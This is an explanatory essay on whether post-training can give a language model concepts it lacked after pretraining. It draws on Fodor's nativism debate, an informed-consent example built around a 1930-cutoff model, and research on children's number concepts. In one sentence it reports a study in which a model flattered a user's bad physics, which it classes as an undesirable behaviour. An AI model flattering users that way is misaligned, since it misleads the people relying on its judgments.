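# Can training give an AI model a concept it did not have after pretraining?

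## What it means for a model to lack a concept

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, that learns to produce text by training on text people have written. Developers train it in stages. The first and largest, pretraining, leaves the model with a set of concepts, which philosophers call an ontology. A concept is an internal representation used to sort cases, such as telling a contract from a gift, and to draw inferences, such as that breaking a contract has consequences because contracts are binding. Researchers disagree about whether later training can add concepts or can only select among the existing ones, combine them and extend them to new cases.

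The answer matters most for attempts to teach a model human values, because people state their values using concepts such as fairness, cruelty or consent. Suppose a model lacks one of these concepts, and training can only re-use concepts it already has. A developer who rewards the right behaviour will then get a model that pursues an approximation of the value, which matches it in familiar cases but differs from it in others. The developer may not notice, since tests mostly contain familiar cases.

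*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) argues that what someone can value depends on the concepts they have. Its example is a pedestrian who stands in a bike lane because she doesn't know what a bike lane is. An observer who assumes she does know will conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her. Here the human lacks the concept, but it could be just as damaging for a machine to lack one.

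### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In pretraining, the model receives the opening of a document and predicts what comes next. Whenever it predicts badly, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the strengths of the connections inside the network. Nobody writes the concepts in by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how an image model's first layers come to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces and objects. Models trained on text learn in a similar way. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that a model can't reliably continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 without some grasp of multiplication, or continue a story about two rivals for a job without some idea of what each of them wants. A model that has had only this training is called a base model.

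All training after pretraining is called post-training. One kind, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model further on a much smaller set of examples, typically prompts paired with good responses, to make those responses more probable. Formally, it minimises the average of $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, point out that this formula does not restrict where the examples come from, in reply to the common description of fine-tuning as mere imitation. A human expert, a search program or a stronger model may have written the examples, which may then introduce behaviour that the base model would almost never produce. But if no example contains the desired behaviour, minimising this average gives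 the model no way to discover it.

Reinforcement learning works from scores. The model writes its own responses, a person or a program grades them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the base model. With that penalty, the best attainable distribution over responses is

$$q^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

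where $p_0$ is the base model's probability, $R$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Training of this kind multiplies what is already there. Take a response that the base model gives once in a million tries, and a rival that it gives half the time. The rare one draws level only when its lead in reward, divided by $\beta$, reaches about 13. That can happen, and the change will look sudden. A response with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the reward. Real models almost never assign an exact zero, so Li and Liu ask what a model can produce within a finite budget of sampling, search and training. They call this set its accessible support.

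### Concepts, words, facts and features

Having a word doesn't guarantee having the concept. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) describes an image classifier that had attached the label "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves. It also notes that physicists who followed Aristotle used "motion" to explain changes of quality, while those who followed Newton used it to explain the mechanics of projectiles.

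Learning a fact is also different from learning a concept. A model can learn who won last week's election without needing a new concept. Rane and colleagues describe the classic experiment in which a young child watches the same amount of liquid go into a short wide glass and a tall thin one, then insists that the tall glass holds more. The child has seen everything relevant but, on their reading, lacks the concept of volume needed to draw the right conclusion from the facts.

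Researchers who study the insides of networks often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate patterns, called features, only a few of which are active at once. A single feature does not necessarily correspond to a whole concept. Marks and colleagues cite work in which a model's representation of "evil" split into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), a study that used features to steer what a model learns from people's preferences, found that undesirable behaviours such as flattering a user's bad physics were compositions of several concepts. It suggests that reliable control will require grouping features into concepts at several levels of detail. Failing to find a single feature for a concept is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it, and finding a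 feature that responds to the concept's name is weak evidence that the model has it, since the feature may track only the word.

Researchers disagree about whether language models have concepts at all. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) gives some evidence that they do. Models in the study predicted the terms that matched thousands of descriptions of everyday objects. Their internal representations combined definition-like structure with the graded membership of human concepts, in which something can belong to a category to a greater or lesser degree. But everyday objects are probably among the easier concepts, and most of the concepts people use to state values are very different from concepts like "teapot".

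### Four cases

A model may already use the concept that a developer wants it to act on. Current assistants, for example, can recognise sarcasm. Training then only has to connect the concept to the model's behaviour, and a small set of examples is often enough. Li and Liu expect fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to have similar effects in this case, because both strengthen something the model produces under ordinary sampling.

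A latent concept is one that the model represents but doesn't use or name when asked in the ordinary way. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) gives an example. The researchers trained small models on episodes of which a quarter followed a richer family of rules, then for 20,000 more steps on data without any such episodes. The models came to behave as if a rule of that kind had a prior probability of about one in 25 million, but the researchers could still detect the evidence for the rule in the models' internal activity. A latent concept needs elicitation, which is training that brings out what the model could already represent. Training with reward can work well, because the right response tends to appear somewhere among many samples and the algorithm can amplify it.

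Some concepts are constructible, meaning that the model lacks them as units but can build them from parts. For example, a model may well have no ready-made representation of prime numbers whose digits add up to ten, but if it has "prime" and "digit sum", a one-sentence definition supplies the rest. Explanation and practice in combining the parts suit this case better than reward alone, which can only strengthen the right combination once the model has found it. Li and Liu describe a barrier when a behaviour requires a chain of individually unlikely steps.

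An absent concept is one that the model neither represents nor can build from what it has. Any definition in the model's existing terms will be slightly wrong, and sampling will produce a fitting response only by luck. Training would have to teach the concept in the strict sense, by adding structure that the model did not have. This presumably takes far more varied material than elicitation does. In Li and Liu's mathematics, this is the unsupported regime, where the base model's probability of a fitting response approaches zero and training can no longer be described as reweighting.

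Li and Liu's regimes match the four cases only loosely, because they classify behaviours, and a model can produce the right behaviour from the wrong concept. For the same reason, a developer who mistakes an absent concept for a latent one will train briefly, see the scores rise and end up with an approximation of the concept. A developer who makes the opposite mistake will waste effort and credit post-training with a concept that pretraining had supplied.

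### Informed consent and a model of 1930

Suppose developers want to teach the concept of informed consent to a model whose training text stops at the end of 1930. Under this concept, a patient's agreement to treatment counts only if the patient gives it freely, after learning and understanding what the treatment involves, its risks and the alternatives. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several real vintage models of this kind, including Talkie-1930, which has 13 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1930.

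The term "informed consent" is usually dated to after that cutoff. The encyclopedia article *Informed Consent* dates its first appearance to 1957, and LSU's *Informed Consent*, a page on medical law, gives the traditional view that litigation over it began in the same year. Both dates refer to a California case, *Salgo v. Leland Stanford etc. Bd. Trustees*. Martin Salgo, 55, went into hospital for X-ray pictures of his aorta and woke the next morning with his legs permanently paralysed. His doctors admitted that they had not explained the possible dangers. Writing for the appeal court, Bray held that a physician who withholds facts needed for "an intelligent consent" violates a duty to the patient. The term itself appears a few lines later, in a passage that allows doctors some discretion over how they discuss risk, so long as it is consistent with "the full disclosure of facts necessary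 to an informed consent".

The term is at least ten years older than that. Moreno (1997), in *Reassessing the Influence of the Nuremberg Code on American Medical Ethics*, quotes a letter of November 1947 in which Carroll Wilson, general manager of the US Atomic Energy Commission, required that a patient give "complete and informed consent in writing". ACHRE, the government committee that investigated the radiation experiments of those years, quotes the same letter in *The AEC's Reaction*. Wilson had set out the idea without the phrase in April 1947, when he required doctors to certify that the patient was in an understanding state of mind, had heard about the treatment and its possible effects, and was willing. All of this is still after 1930, so the cutoff holds for the term, although the words "informed consent" may have appeared together in older text in some looser sense.

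It doesn't hold for the parts of informed consent. In 1914 Benjamin Cardozo, a judge on New York's highest court, wrote in the Schloendorff case that every sane adult is entitled to decide "what shall be done with his own body", and that a surgeon who operates without consent, except in an emergency, commits an assault. Relias Media's *1914 Case Established Informed Consent Principles* reprints the passage. Around 1900 the army surgeon Walter Reed used formal procedures to obtain volunteers' consent for yellow fever experiments. Surgeons' records show rudimentary rules for obtaining consent from the middle of the nineteenth century, and in the same century the Connecticut physician Worthington Hooker argued against deceiving patients for their own good. According to a summary by the American Institute of Physics, the radiation committee found that the concept of informed consent itself had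 been in common use in human experiments since Reed's day.

That evidence suggests that a model could build the concept from ones it already has. A model trained on text up to 1930 has the concepts of a right over one's own body, a duty not to deceive, and the old legal rule that fraud can undo an agreement. Together, these come close to the target concept.

According to the encyclopedia article, which takes the other side, surgeons before the 1950s asked permission largely to protect their reputations, to avoid lawsuits, and because it is awkward to operate on someone who hasn't agreed. On this view, none of this amounted to a right to decide after being properly informed. The 1914 concept required only that the patient agree, while the newer one also requires that the patient understand enough for the agreement to count. In practice, a patient can agree without understanding enough. In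 1963 researchers injected live cancer cells into 22 patients at a Brooklyn hospital. They told some of the patients that they were part of an experiment, but not what was in the syringe. A model with only the 1914 concept would check whether those patients had agreed, and might find nothing wrong.

Even people who had all the component concepts were slow to combine them. In a survey from the late 1960s, which the article also reports, half of the physicians thought it medically proper to remove a woman's breast on the basis of the blanket form she had signed on admission, and 30 per cent thought it ethically proper. They may never have acquired the new concept, or they may have had it and disagreed with it. An observer of a trained model would face the same ambiguity, and it remains arguable whether the concept in this example was constructible or absent.

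### Two answers

One answer is that post-training only reuses what pretraining supplied. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held a stronger view about people, that nobody ever learns a new basic concept. For language models, the best-known version is the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and later learns mainly which style of response to give. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it, then measure how much shorter the program gets when it can call on a trained model. Their tasks covered mathematics, translation and instruction following, and for some of them a 151-kilobyte program that could call on the model was enough for strong performance.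 If a model needs so little added information to perform well, it must already have had most of the ability.

Marks and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders trained on a base model's internal activations usually still work after post-training. This is what we would expect if post-training mainly selects a character for the model to play and leaves its "conceptual vocabulary" unchanged. Attempts to teach a model something new after pretraining also often fail. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a model that had never learned to correct mistakes because it had seen only error-free solutions to mathematics problems in pretraining. Fine-tuning could teach it this skill only if the fine-tuning lasted about as long as pretraining had.

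Those who think training can add concepts interpret some of the same results differently. They argue that if fine-tuning works once it is long enough, then pretraining and post-training differ in the amount and kind of material, not in principle. A program's small size does not prove that it added nothing new, because 151 kilobytes can hold about 25,000 words of plain English, far more than anyone needs to explain informed consent. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also found that getting the best performance from models that had only been pretrained typically required programs of megabytes to gigabytes. Marks and colleagues themselves acknowledge that some representations in post-trained models are new, and that current tools may be better at finding the re-used ones.

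At least one apparent case of discovery also comes from robotics. In *ADEPT* (2026), further training on peg insertion mostly refined grasps that a robot hand already had. On a dish-placing task, the hand started with no competent grasp, only plausible attempts that failed, and training still produced new behaviour. However, a grasp isn't a concept, and training could build on the failed attempts. *ADEPT* adds that tasks that overlap little with the pretrained skills may need broader pretraining.

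If post-training only re-uses existing concepts, lessons on informed consent will leave the 1930 model with some mixture of permission, honesty and bodily right. Further lessons will change the proportions, but the mixture will still give the wrong answer for some patients. If training can add concepts, enough cases, explanations and argument should eventually give the model a new representation that it can apply to patients unlike any in its lessons.

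## Fodor's argument that no concept can be learned, and the replies

Fodor set out his argument in *The Language of Thought* (1975). He was writing about people, but the argument doesn't depend on any detail of human psychology. If it is sound, no learner can learn a new concept, so neither pretraining nor post-training can teach a model one.

Fodor started from a standard psychology experiment. *Radical Concept Nativism* (Laurence and Margolis, 2002) describes a version in which a subject looks at cards and says which of them are "flurg", and the experimenter tells her whether she is right. Suppose "flurg" means green. She may first guess that it means circular, then drop the idea when the experimenter rejects a red circle. Eventually she settles on the hypothesis that the flurg cards are the green ones, and from then on she sorts them correctly. But she could form that hypothesis only because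 she could already think of a card as green, so she has learned a new word for a concept she already had.

Fodor thought that all concept learning would have to work like this. His argument has three premises:

1. To learn a concept is to form a hypothesis about which things fall under it, and to test that hypothesis against evidence.
2. A learner can form a hypothesis only out of representations it already has.
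3. Forming the right hypothesis about a concept requires that very concept.

It follows that anyone who can learn a concept already has it. Fodor defended the first premise by distinguishing learning from other ways of acquiring a concept. A blow to the head or a surgical implant might conceivably give someone a new concept, but nobody would call that learning. He thought the difference was that in learning, experience gives the learner evidence, and hypothesis testing was the only process he could think of in which it does.

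### Primitive and complex concepts

The 1975 argument does not rule out learning complex concepts, which consist of other concepts, as "big red barn" consists of "big", "red" and "barn". Someone who has the parts can use them to state the hypothesis, and so can learn the whole. A primitive concept has no parts, so the only way to state the hypothesis is to use the concept itself. Of the four cases above, Fodor's early argument allows a learner to acquire a constructible concept but not an absent one.

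That exception would matter a great deal if most concepts with a word of their own were built from simpler ones, as "bachelor" seems to be from "unmarried" and "man". Fodor argued in 1981 that they aren't, using the verb "paint" as his example. Painting something can't just be covering it with paint, because an exploding paint factory covers the bystanders without painting them. Adding that a person must do it doesn't help, since someone who kicks a bucket of paint over her shoes hasn't painted them. Requiring that it be done on purpose isn't enough either, because Michelangelo covered the Sistine ceiling on purpose, but Fodor held that he was painting a picture on the ceiling and not painting the ceiling. If the main intention has to be to cover the surface, then Michelangelo would count as painting his brush each time he dipped it. Laurence and Margolis suspect that some of these cases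 only sound odd and don't refute the definitions, but few everyday words have a definition that everyone accepts.

Fodor concluded from this that nearly every concept with its own word is innate, including the concept of a carburettor. An adult knows some 60,000 words, so this would mean at least 60,000 innate concepts. The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that evolution couldn't have foreseen carburettors. Laurence and Margolis point out that this may be a good reason to reject Fodor's conclusion, but it leaves open which premise is false.

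*Learning Matters* (Margolis and Laurence, 2011) reconstructs three changes Fodor made to his position in 2008. He dropped the exception for complex concepts, arguing that a learner must already represent "green or triangular" as such to test whether the things in a category are the ones that are green or triangular. He concluded that "the whole notion of concept learning is per se confused". He also stopped inferring that concepts are innate, and allowed that perhaps none are. Instead, he proposed that people acquire concepts in two stages. They first learn a stereotype, a statistical summary of what the members of a category tend to be like. The brain then turns the stereotype into a concept by a biological process that has no psychological explanation.

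Margolis and Laurence find this inconsistent. If all learning is circular hypothesis testing, people can't learn stereotypes either, and if they can learn stereotypes in some other way, they may be able to learn concepts that way too. The biological account also has trouble explaining concepts that depend on culture. Everyone sees rocks fall and tides turn, but only people who have encountered Newton's physics, or what came after it, have his concept of gravity. People who have the concept of purgatory got it from sermons and books, without seeing purgatory itself. A model trained only on text gets all its concepts in a similar way, from text and without seeing the things described.

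### Learning without the finished hypothesis

Margolis and Laurence answer the 2008 claim about complex concepts by attacking the third premise. They describe a dancer who has missed the class on a Scottish country dance called Maxwell's Rant. She watches from the side, forms a partial and mistaken idea of the sequence, then watches again and corrects it. Finally she notices the one move she had left out, and she knows what the whole sequence must be, although she hasn't yet put it together in her mind. She tested only earlier, incomplete versions, so the testing didn't require the finished concept.

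They also attack the first premise, because many people acquire complex concepts without testing anything. A logic student acquires the concept of a valid argument when she hears that an argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. A traveller who thought all swans were white acquires the concept "black swan" when he sees one.

Primitive concepts are harder to account for, and Laurence and Margolis do so using Fodor's own theory of what gives a mental symbol its meaning. On that theory, a symbol means "zebra" if zebras reliably activate it, and if anything else that activates it, such as a horse in bad light, does so only because zebras do. Acquiring the concept means getting into a state where this is true. A child who meets a zebra forms a new mental symbol and stores the animal's shape, stripes and gait with it. She also assumes that animals of one kind share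 some hidden nature that makes them look as they do, so she will stop applying the symbol to an animal if she learns that it is a painted horse. She doesn't need a hypothesis about what makes something a zebra to do any of this.

Experiments on children give this account some support. In one, three-year-olds who had heard a new noun for an object accepted the noun for other objects of the same shape 95 per cent of the time, and for objects of a different shape 60 per cent of the time. In another, four- and five-year-olds were more likely to think that a dog's identity or function had changed if it lost its insides than if it lost its fur.

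Fodor replied that the child in this story learns a theory about zebras and acquires the concept only as a by-product. After all, someone could acquire the same theory from a blow to the head. Margolis and Laurence answer that a freak case can't show that the ordinary case isn't learning. That seems right, since Fodor claimed that no concept can be learned, and one ordinary example is enough to refute him.

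Cain (2013), in *Learning, Concept Acquisition and Psychological Essentialism*, accepts that a learner could acquire a primitive concept in this way but doubts that children do. His example is milk, which is both a liquid with a certain chemistry and something that a mammal's body makes to feed its young. Cain thinks that a chemically identical liquid synthesised by reptiles on another planet wouldn't be milk. A child who decides to call "that kind of stuff" milk hasn't settled which of the two kinds she means, and assuming that the stuff has some hidden nature doesn't settle it. This is a serious problem for teaching by example. If every patient in a set of lessons on consent has both signed a form and understood the treatment, the learner can't tell from the examples which of these matters.

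The philosopher Ned Block had suggested a different reply, which Laurence and Margolis also discuss. When he studied physics, he learned "energy", "momentum" and "mass" together, without definitions in words he already knew. He learned how they relate to one another, how some of them relate to older terms, and how to get the right numbers. If a concept's content lies in its inferential connections, a learner can acquire a whole group of concepts together without building any of them from older ones. But it is hard to say which connections count. If all of them do, every change of belief alters every concept, and a single step of fine-tuning would give a model an entirely new set of concepts.

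### Coining a concept from a word

Weiskopf (2008), in *The origins of concepts*, proposes that people make new primitive concepts in two steps. The learner first judges that there is a category worth tracking and picks it out by a description. She then coins a new mental symbol for whatever fits that description. For example, a child who watches her father shave can think of "the kind of thing Daddy uses on his face every morning". Her new symbol stands for razors, not for the description, so she can still think about razors after he has grown a beard.

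Often the description comes from language. When a teacher applies the word "fragile" to a glass, a biscuit and a dry leaf, a child who sees no resemblance can still think of "the property the teacher is calling fragile" and coin a symbol for it. Weiskopf cites evidence that words have this effect from a very early age. Nine-month-olds watched a toy duck and a ball come out one at a time from behind a screen. The infants tracked them as separate objects if an adult had used a different word for each, but not if the adult had used the same word for both or if the infants had heard two different tones instead of words.

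Weiskopf presents this as an attack on the first premise, because coining a symbol isn't testing a hypothesis. Cain classes it as an attack on the third, since the child can describe the category before she has the concept. It weakens both premises. One objection is that the new symbol only repackages an old description. Weiskopf answers that being a razor and being the thing Daddy shaves with are different properties, even when exactly the same objects have both, and that before coining the symbol the child could think directly only about the second. So her mind can now express more if we count the properties she can think about directly, but not if we count the objects she can pick out.

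This helps less with informed consent than with razors. After one lesson, a model of 1930 could probably coin a symbol for "whatever my teachers call informed consent", and the symbol might even refer to the right thing. But it wouldn't yet help the model sort patients or draw inferences about them, and a concept in the sense used here has to help with both.

### Acquisition that contents do not explain

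All of these replies explain a new concept partly by what the learner could already represent, such as stripes, hidden natures or fathers' habits. Nicholas Shea thinks this concedes too much. He first made the point in *Acquiring a new concept is not explicable-by-content* (2011), a comment on a book by the developmental psychologist Susan Carey, and developed it in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content* (2016). Fodor and most of his critics assume that a psychological explanation of a new concept must show how it follows rationally from the contents of older representations. Shea rejects that assumption, which lies behind the first two premises of Fodor's argument, and uses neural networks to show how it fails.

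Defenders of neural networks say that a network spreads each representation over many units. Fodor replied that if those units are just neurons, the claim is about the brain's hardware and not about psychology. If they are themselves small representations, the network builds complex concepts from simpler ones, as older theories already held. Laurence and Margolis largely agreed with him that networks have no special advantage in explaining how concepts could be learned.

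Shea offers a third possibility, that the units carry information without representing anything. A unit carries information about vowels if its activity makes it more or less likely that the current letter is a vowel. Even a network with random weights carries a lot of this kind of information. One of his examples is NETtalk, a network from 1987 that learned to turn English spelling into sounds. Before training, the activity of its hidden layer, the units between input and output, didn't fall into any relevant groups. Once the network could produce the right sounds, the activity had separated into a region for vowels and a region for consonants. Shea argues that those regions are new representations even by Fodor's own theory of content, and that training made them out of parts that represented nothing.

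### Rey and Carey on what it is to have a concept

Carey argues in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) that children acquire some concepts they couldn't have built from their earlier ones. On her account, they do this by first learning a set of linked symbols and giving them meaning later, a process she calls bootstrapping. Rey defends Fodor against her in *Innate and Learned* (2014). He distinguishes manifesting a concept, which means being able to use it now, from possessing it, which means that it could become manifest. Carey's studies show children coming to manifest concepts, but Rey doubts that any such evidence bears on a mind's expressive power, the range of things it could represent with the basic concepts and logic it starts with.

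His second objection uses a riddle of Nelson Goodman's. Something is "grue" if it is green and has been examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and has not been examined before then. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, so the evidence equally supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". A child's experience likewise fits infinitely many hypotheses about what a word means. Rey argues that bootstrapping can't select one of them unless the child's mind can already express it, which is the ability Carey wants to explain.

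Carey's answer, *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (2014), calls Rey's notion of possession "unproblematic, but empty". Everyone agrees that a person who acquires the concept of a quark was born able to acquire it. The dispute is over whether the concept was already there in any stronger sense, and Carey uses the example of indigo buntings to argue that it needn't have been. These birds migrate at night and steer by the stars. A nestling learns which way is north by finding the point around which the sky turns and storing the pattern of stars there. In a planetarium where the sky turns around a different point, young buntings learn that point instead and later steer by it. A bunting could learn any of a huge number of points as north, but it never had a list of them in its head and doesn't choose between candidates.

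Carey grants that the bunting's north is probably closer to perception than to a concept, but she thinks that people form concepts of kinds of object in a similar way. Someone who sees a kangaroo for the first time sets up a new symbol for animals of the same kind, and everything they believe about the kind remains open to revision, including whether it is new. According to Carey, they don't form the concept of a "kangadile", which is a kangaroo until 2040 and a crocodile afterwards, because the mechanism doesn't produce concepts like that. Every real learning mechanism has built-in constraints, which psychologists have to discover by experiment. This explains how a learner can reach one concept without comparing it to all the others, but it doesn't solve Goodman's riddle, which asks what justifies the inference to "green".

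She also concedes that nobody knows how much logic infants have, and that if it turned out to be enough to define the whole numbers, she would withdraw her claim that learning to count increases expressive power. She would still maintain that children don't in fact get their number concepts by defining them. In his conclusion, Rey also concedes that concepts may be both innate and often learned, and that learning can increase what he calls a child's "functioning psychological expressive power". So they disagree mainly about which kind of power matters. For anyone training a model it is surely the functioning kind, because a concept that the model could have had but doesn't have can't help it protect a patient.

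### The argument applied to a neural network

These papers say nothing about large language models, so what follows extends their arguments and isn't something that any of them claims. The algorithm that adjusts a model's weights is usually some form of gradient descent. It works out how the error $L$ on some examples would change if each weight $w$ were slightly larger, and moves the weight a small step the other way:

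$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The procedure contains no hypothesis about what consent is, or about anything else. If this is a way of learning concepts, then Fodor's first premise is false.

A defender of Fodor could reply that the weights at any moment amount to a hypothesis, which each training step tests and revises. Machine-learning researchers do call the set of functions that a network could compute its hypothesis space. But Margolis and Laurence have answered a similar argument about people. If the hypothesis is only implicit in the process, there is no reason to think that the learner represented the concept beforehand, so learning it need not be circular. The defender could also reply that gradient descent is more like brain surgery than learning, because an outside algorithm edits the network. Perhaps it is, but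 surgery doesn't normally leave a patient with beliefs that match a set of examples. In any case, the distinction between learning a concept and acquiring it some other way doesn't matter to a developer who just wants the model to have it.

The more stubborn objection is that the architecture, meaning the network's fixed arrangement of units and connections, could always have computed the concept, so that training only selected it from what was available. A very small network shows what is right about this. Let two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each be 0 or 1, and let the task be to detect when exactly one of them is 1. Two hidden units and an output unit can do it:

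$$h_1 = [x_1 + x_2 > 0.5], \qquad h_2 = [x_1 + x_2 > 1.5], \qquad y = [h_1 - h_2 > 0.5]$$

Each bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 if it doesn't. The first hidden unit detects "at least one", the second detects "both", and the output is 1 when the first is on and the second is off. Without the hidden units, no choice of weights would work. The output would be 1 exactly when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ exceeds some threshold $t$. Then $w_1$ and $w_2$ must each be greater than $t$, their sum must not be, and $t$ can't be negative because the output must be 0 when both inputs are 0. No three numbers meet those conditions. So architectures have limits that no training can overcome.

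But the network with hidden units has nine adjustable numbers, counting the thresholds, and with most random settings it computes something else. Before training, it typically has no unit that detects "exactly one". It may also lack units for "at least one" and "both", in which case it can't have built the new detector from ones it already had. (Gradient descent needs smooth versions of these on-off units, but that doesn't affect the point.) What an architecture can express depends on all the possible settings of its weights, written $\{f_\theta : \theta \in \mathbb{R}^n\}$, where $\theta$ stands for one complete setting of $n$ numbers, but what a trained model represents depends only on the setting it has. So the fact that the network could always have computed "exactly one" doesn't show that it represented it before training.

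The objection also implies that pretraining adds no concepts, which nobody in the dispute about post-training believes. A language model has the same architecture before pretraining, when its weights are random and it produces gibberish, as it has afterwards. If being able to compute a concept under some setting of the weights were enough for having it, the random network would already have "democracy" and "informed consent". Anyone who thinks pretraining supplies concepts is judging a model by what it represents after training, and has to judge post-training by the same standard.

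None of this shows that post-training does add concepts. What a particular course of training can reach from a model's present weights lies between what the model represents now and what its architecture can express. This is close to what Li and Liu call accessible support, and Fodor's argument has no bearing on how large it is. NETtalk started from random weights, whereas fine-tuning starts from a network that already has many representations, and it may usually be easier for gradient descent to adjust one of those than to form a new one. Goodman's riddle also becomes a practical problem here, because two settings of the weights can give the same answers on every training example but different answers about other patients. Which setting gradient descent finds depends on where it started and on biases that nobody chose with consent in mind.

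Fodor's argument is also stronger when a model's weights don't change. Suppose a model works out the meaning of an unfamiliar word during a conversation by proposing definitions and checking them against the examples. It is then doing much the same thing as the subject with the flurg cards. It states its definitions in words it already understands, so any concept it reaches purely in this way is one it could already construct.

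### What would count as a new concept

Suppose that the model of 1930, after its lessons on informed consent, condemns the Brooklyn cancer experiment and gives the right reason. In 1981, Fodor's account of this would have depended on whether the concept has parts. If it is simply agreement plus freedom plus understanding, the model could have learned it, but if it has no definition, the model must have had it from the start. By 2008, Fodor would have denied that the model had learned the concept, though he could have accepted that it had acquired the concept without learning it. Rey could agree that the model can now do more with its concepts, but deny that the range of what it could in principle represent has grown.

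Fodor's critics would look at the model's internal representations and its verdicts on new cases. Laurence and Margolis would look for a representation that informed consent reliably activates, and that a signed form activates only because signed forms usually accompany informed consent. A developer could test for this by telling the model that nobody had explained the form to the patient, and checking whether its verdict changes. For Weiskopf, the model would need a symbol for informed consent itself, which it could keep using if it found out that its teachers had misdescribed some of the cases. Shea would accept a pattern of internal activity that represents informed consent now and represented nothing before the training, whatever it developed from. Carey's standard is the most demanding, because the model would have to use the new representation in its reasoning, and a developer would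 have to show that the model couldn't have defined it from the concepts it had before the training.

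## How children acquire number concepts

Carey's standard for a new concept is hard to apply in most cases, because nobody can say exactly what a concept like fairness contains. It is easier to apply to whole numbers, because mathematicians can state what someone has to grasp to have the concept of seven, and psychologists have spent decades finding out what children grasp at each age. In *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, Carey treats number as the model case of a learner acquiring concepts that it couldn't express using its earlier ones.

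*Ontogenetic Origins of Human Integer Representations* (Carey and Barner, 2019) gives two equivalent ways of defining the whole numbers. One uses the successor function, $S(n) = n + 1$, which takes each number to the next. The other uses Hume's principle, that two sets have the same number of members exactly when the members of one can be paired one to one with the members of the other, with none left over. A child with the concept of seven must have some grasp, perhaps only implicit, that seven is one more than six and that seven cups will match seven saucers.

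### What infants start with

Infants can keep track of a few objects at once. If an experimenter hides one, two or three objects in a box, infants keep searching until they have found them all, but their performance drops sharply with more than three. The usual explanation is that an infant's working memory holds a separate symbol for each object and has room for about three.

Infants also have a rough sense of quantity. *Core Knowledge, Language, and Number* (Spelke, 2017) describes an experiment in which newborns heard sequences of either four or twelve syllables while looking at pictures of four or twelve objects. They looked longer at the picture that matched the number of syllables. Newborns could also tell 6 from 18 but not 4 from 8, so their ability depends on the ratio between the two numbers. Adults who see dots too briefly to count them are more precise, but their ability also depends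 on the ratio.

Neither system can represent exactly seven. The first has no symbols for numbers. It represents three crackers with one symbol per cracker, and it can hold far fewer than seven symbols at once. The second has symbols for quantities, but they work like lengths. It can't represent exactly one, so it can't represent "one more" either. Greater precision wouldn't help, because pairing cups with saucers requires representing each cup, and a magnitude represents only the whole collection.

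Carey adds a third resource, the grammar that distinguishes "a cup" from "some cups". Some languages also have grammatical forms for two things, and a few reportedly for three, but no known language has one for exactly five or any larger exact number.

### Learning to count

Middle-class American children can recite the number words up to about "ten" shortly after their second birthday. According to Carey, the list at first has no more numerical meaning for them than "a, b, c, d". Each word is a placeholder symbol, and all the child knows about "five" is that it comes after "four" and before "six".

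Psychologists use a task called Give-a-Number to find out which number words a child understands. The experimenter puts out perhaps ten toy fish and repeatedly asks the child for different numbers of them. A child is a "two-knower" if she reliably gives two fish when asked for "two" and doesn't give two when asked for other numbers. Young two-year-olds typically become one-knowers first, and give a few fish for any other number word. They learn "two" about seven to nine months later, then "three" and sometimes "four". Between the ages of about three and a half and four, they start to give the right number for every number word they can recite. Psychologists then call them cardinal-principle knowers, after the principle that the last word of a count gives the size of the set.

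Carey explains this sequence by bootstrapping. The child first stores a model of a set with one member and attaches "one" to it, then attaches "two" and "three" to models of sets with two and three members. The child can then apply "two" to any set whose members pair off with those in the model for "two". Grammar seems to help. Children who speak a dialect of Slovenian with a special form for two things learn "one" and "two" sooner than children whose dialect lacks it, although both groups had similar practice in counting.

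The child now has two ordered series, the words in her list and the sets she has names for. She notices that from "one" to "two" to "three", each set has one more member than the last. By analogy, she infers that every word in the list stands for one more than the word before it, including words that had no meaning for her until then. "Seven" now means one more than "six". The new meaning comes from combining several older resources, but on Carey's account the child hasn't defined "seven" in terms that an infant already had.

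### What the long plateaus show

Carey's argument rests on more than slowness, because a child can be slow to learn something for many reasons. During the plateau, children constantly hear and recite the number words, but they interpret the unknown ones with concepts they already have, as if "six" meant "some". A child who is a two-knower on one task is also a two-knower on tasks with quite different demands, such as estimating the size of a set.

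Words for causes make a useful comparison with number words. Carey points out in *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping*, her reply to critics, that nobody has found children using "make" or "break" for months with the wrong meaning. Early in their third year, children even invent causal uses of verbs, saying "eat the baby" to mean "feed the baby". She infers that children have the concept of a cause before they learn to talk about causes.

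The psychologists Rochel Gelman and Randy Gallistel proposed instead that children have number concepts from the start and only need to learn which word names each one. As Spelke explains, the plateaus can't rule this out. A child who can't yet count can't tell seven ducks from eight, so even if she has the concept of seven, she will have trouble connecting it with the word. Researchers therefore needed a test without number words.

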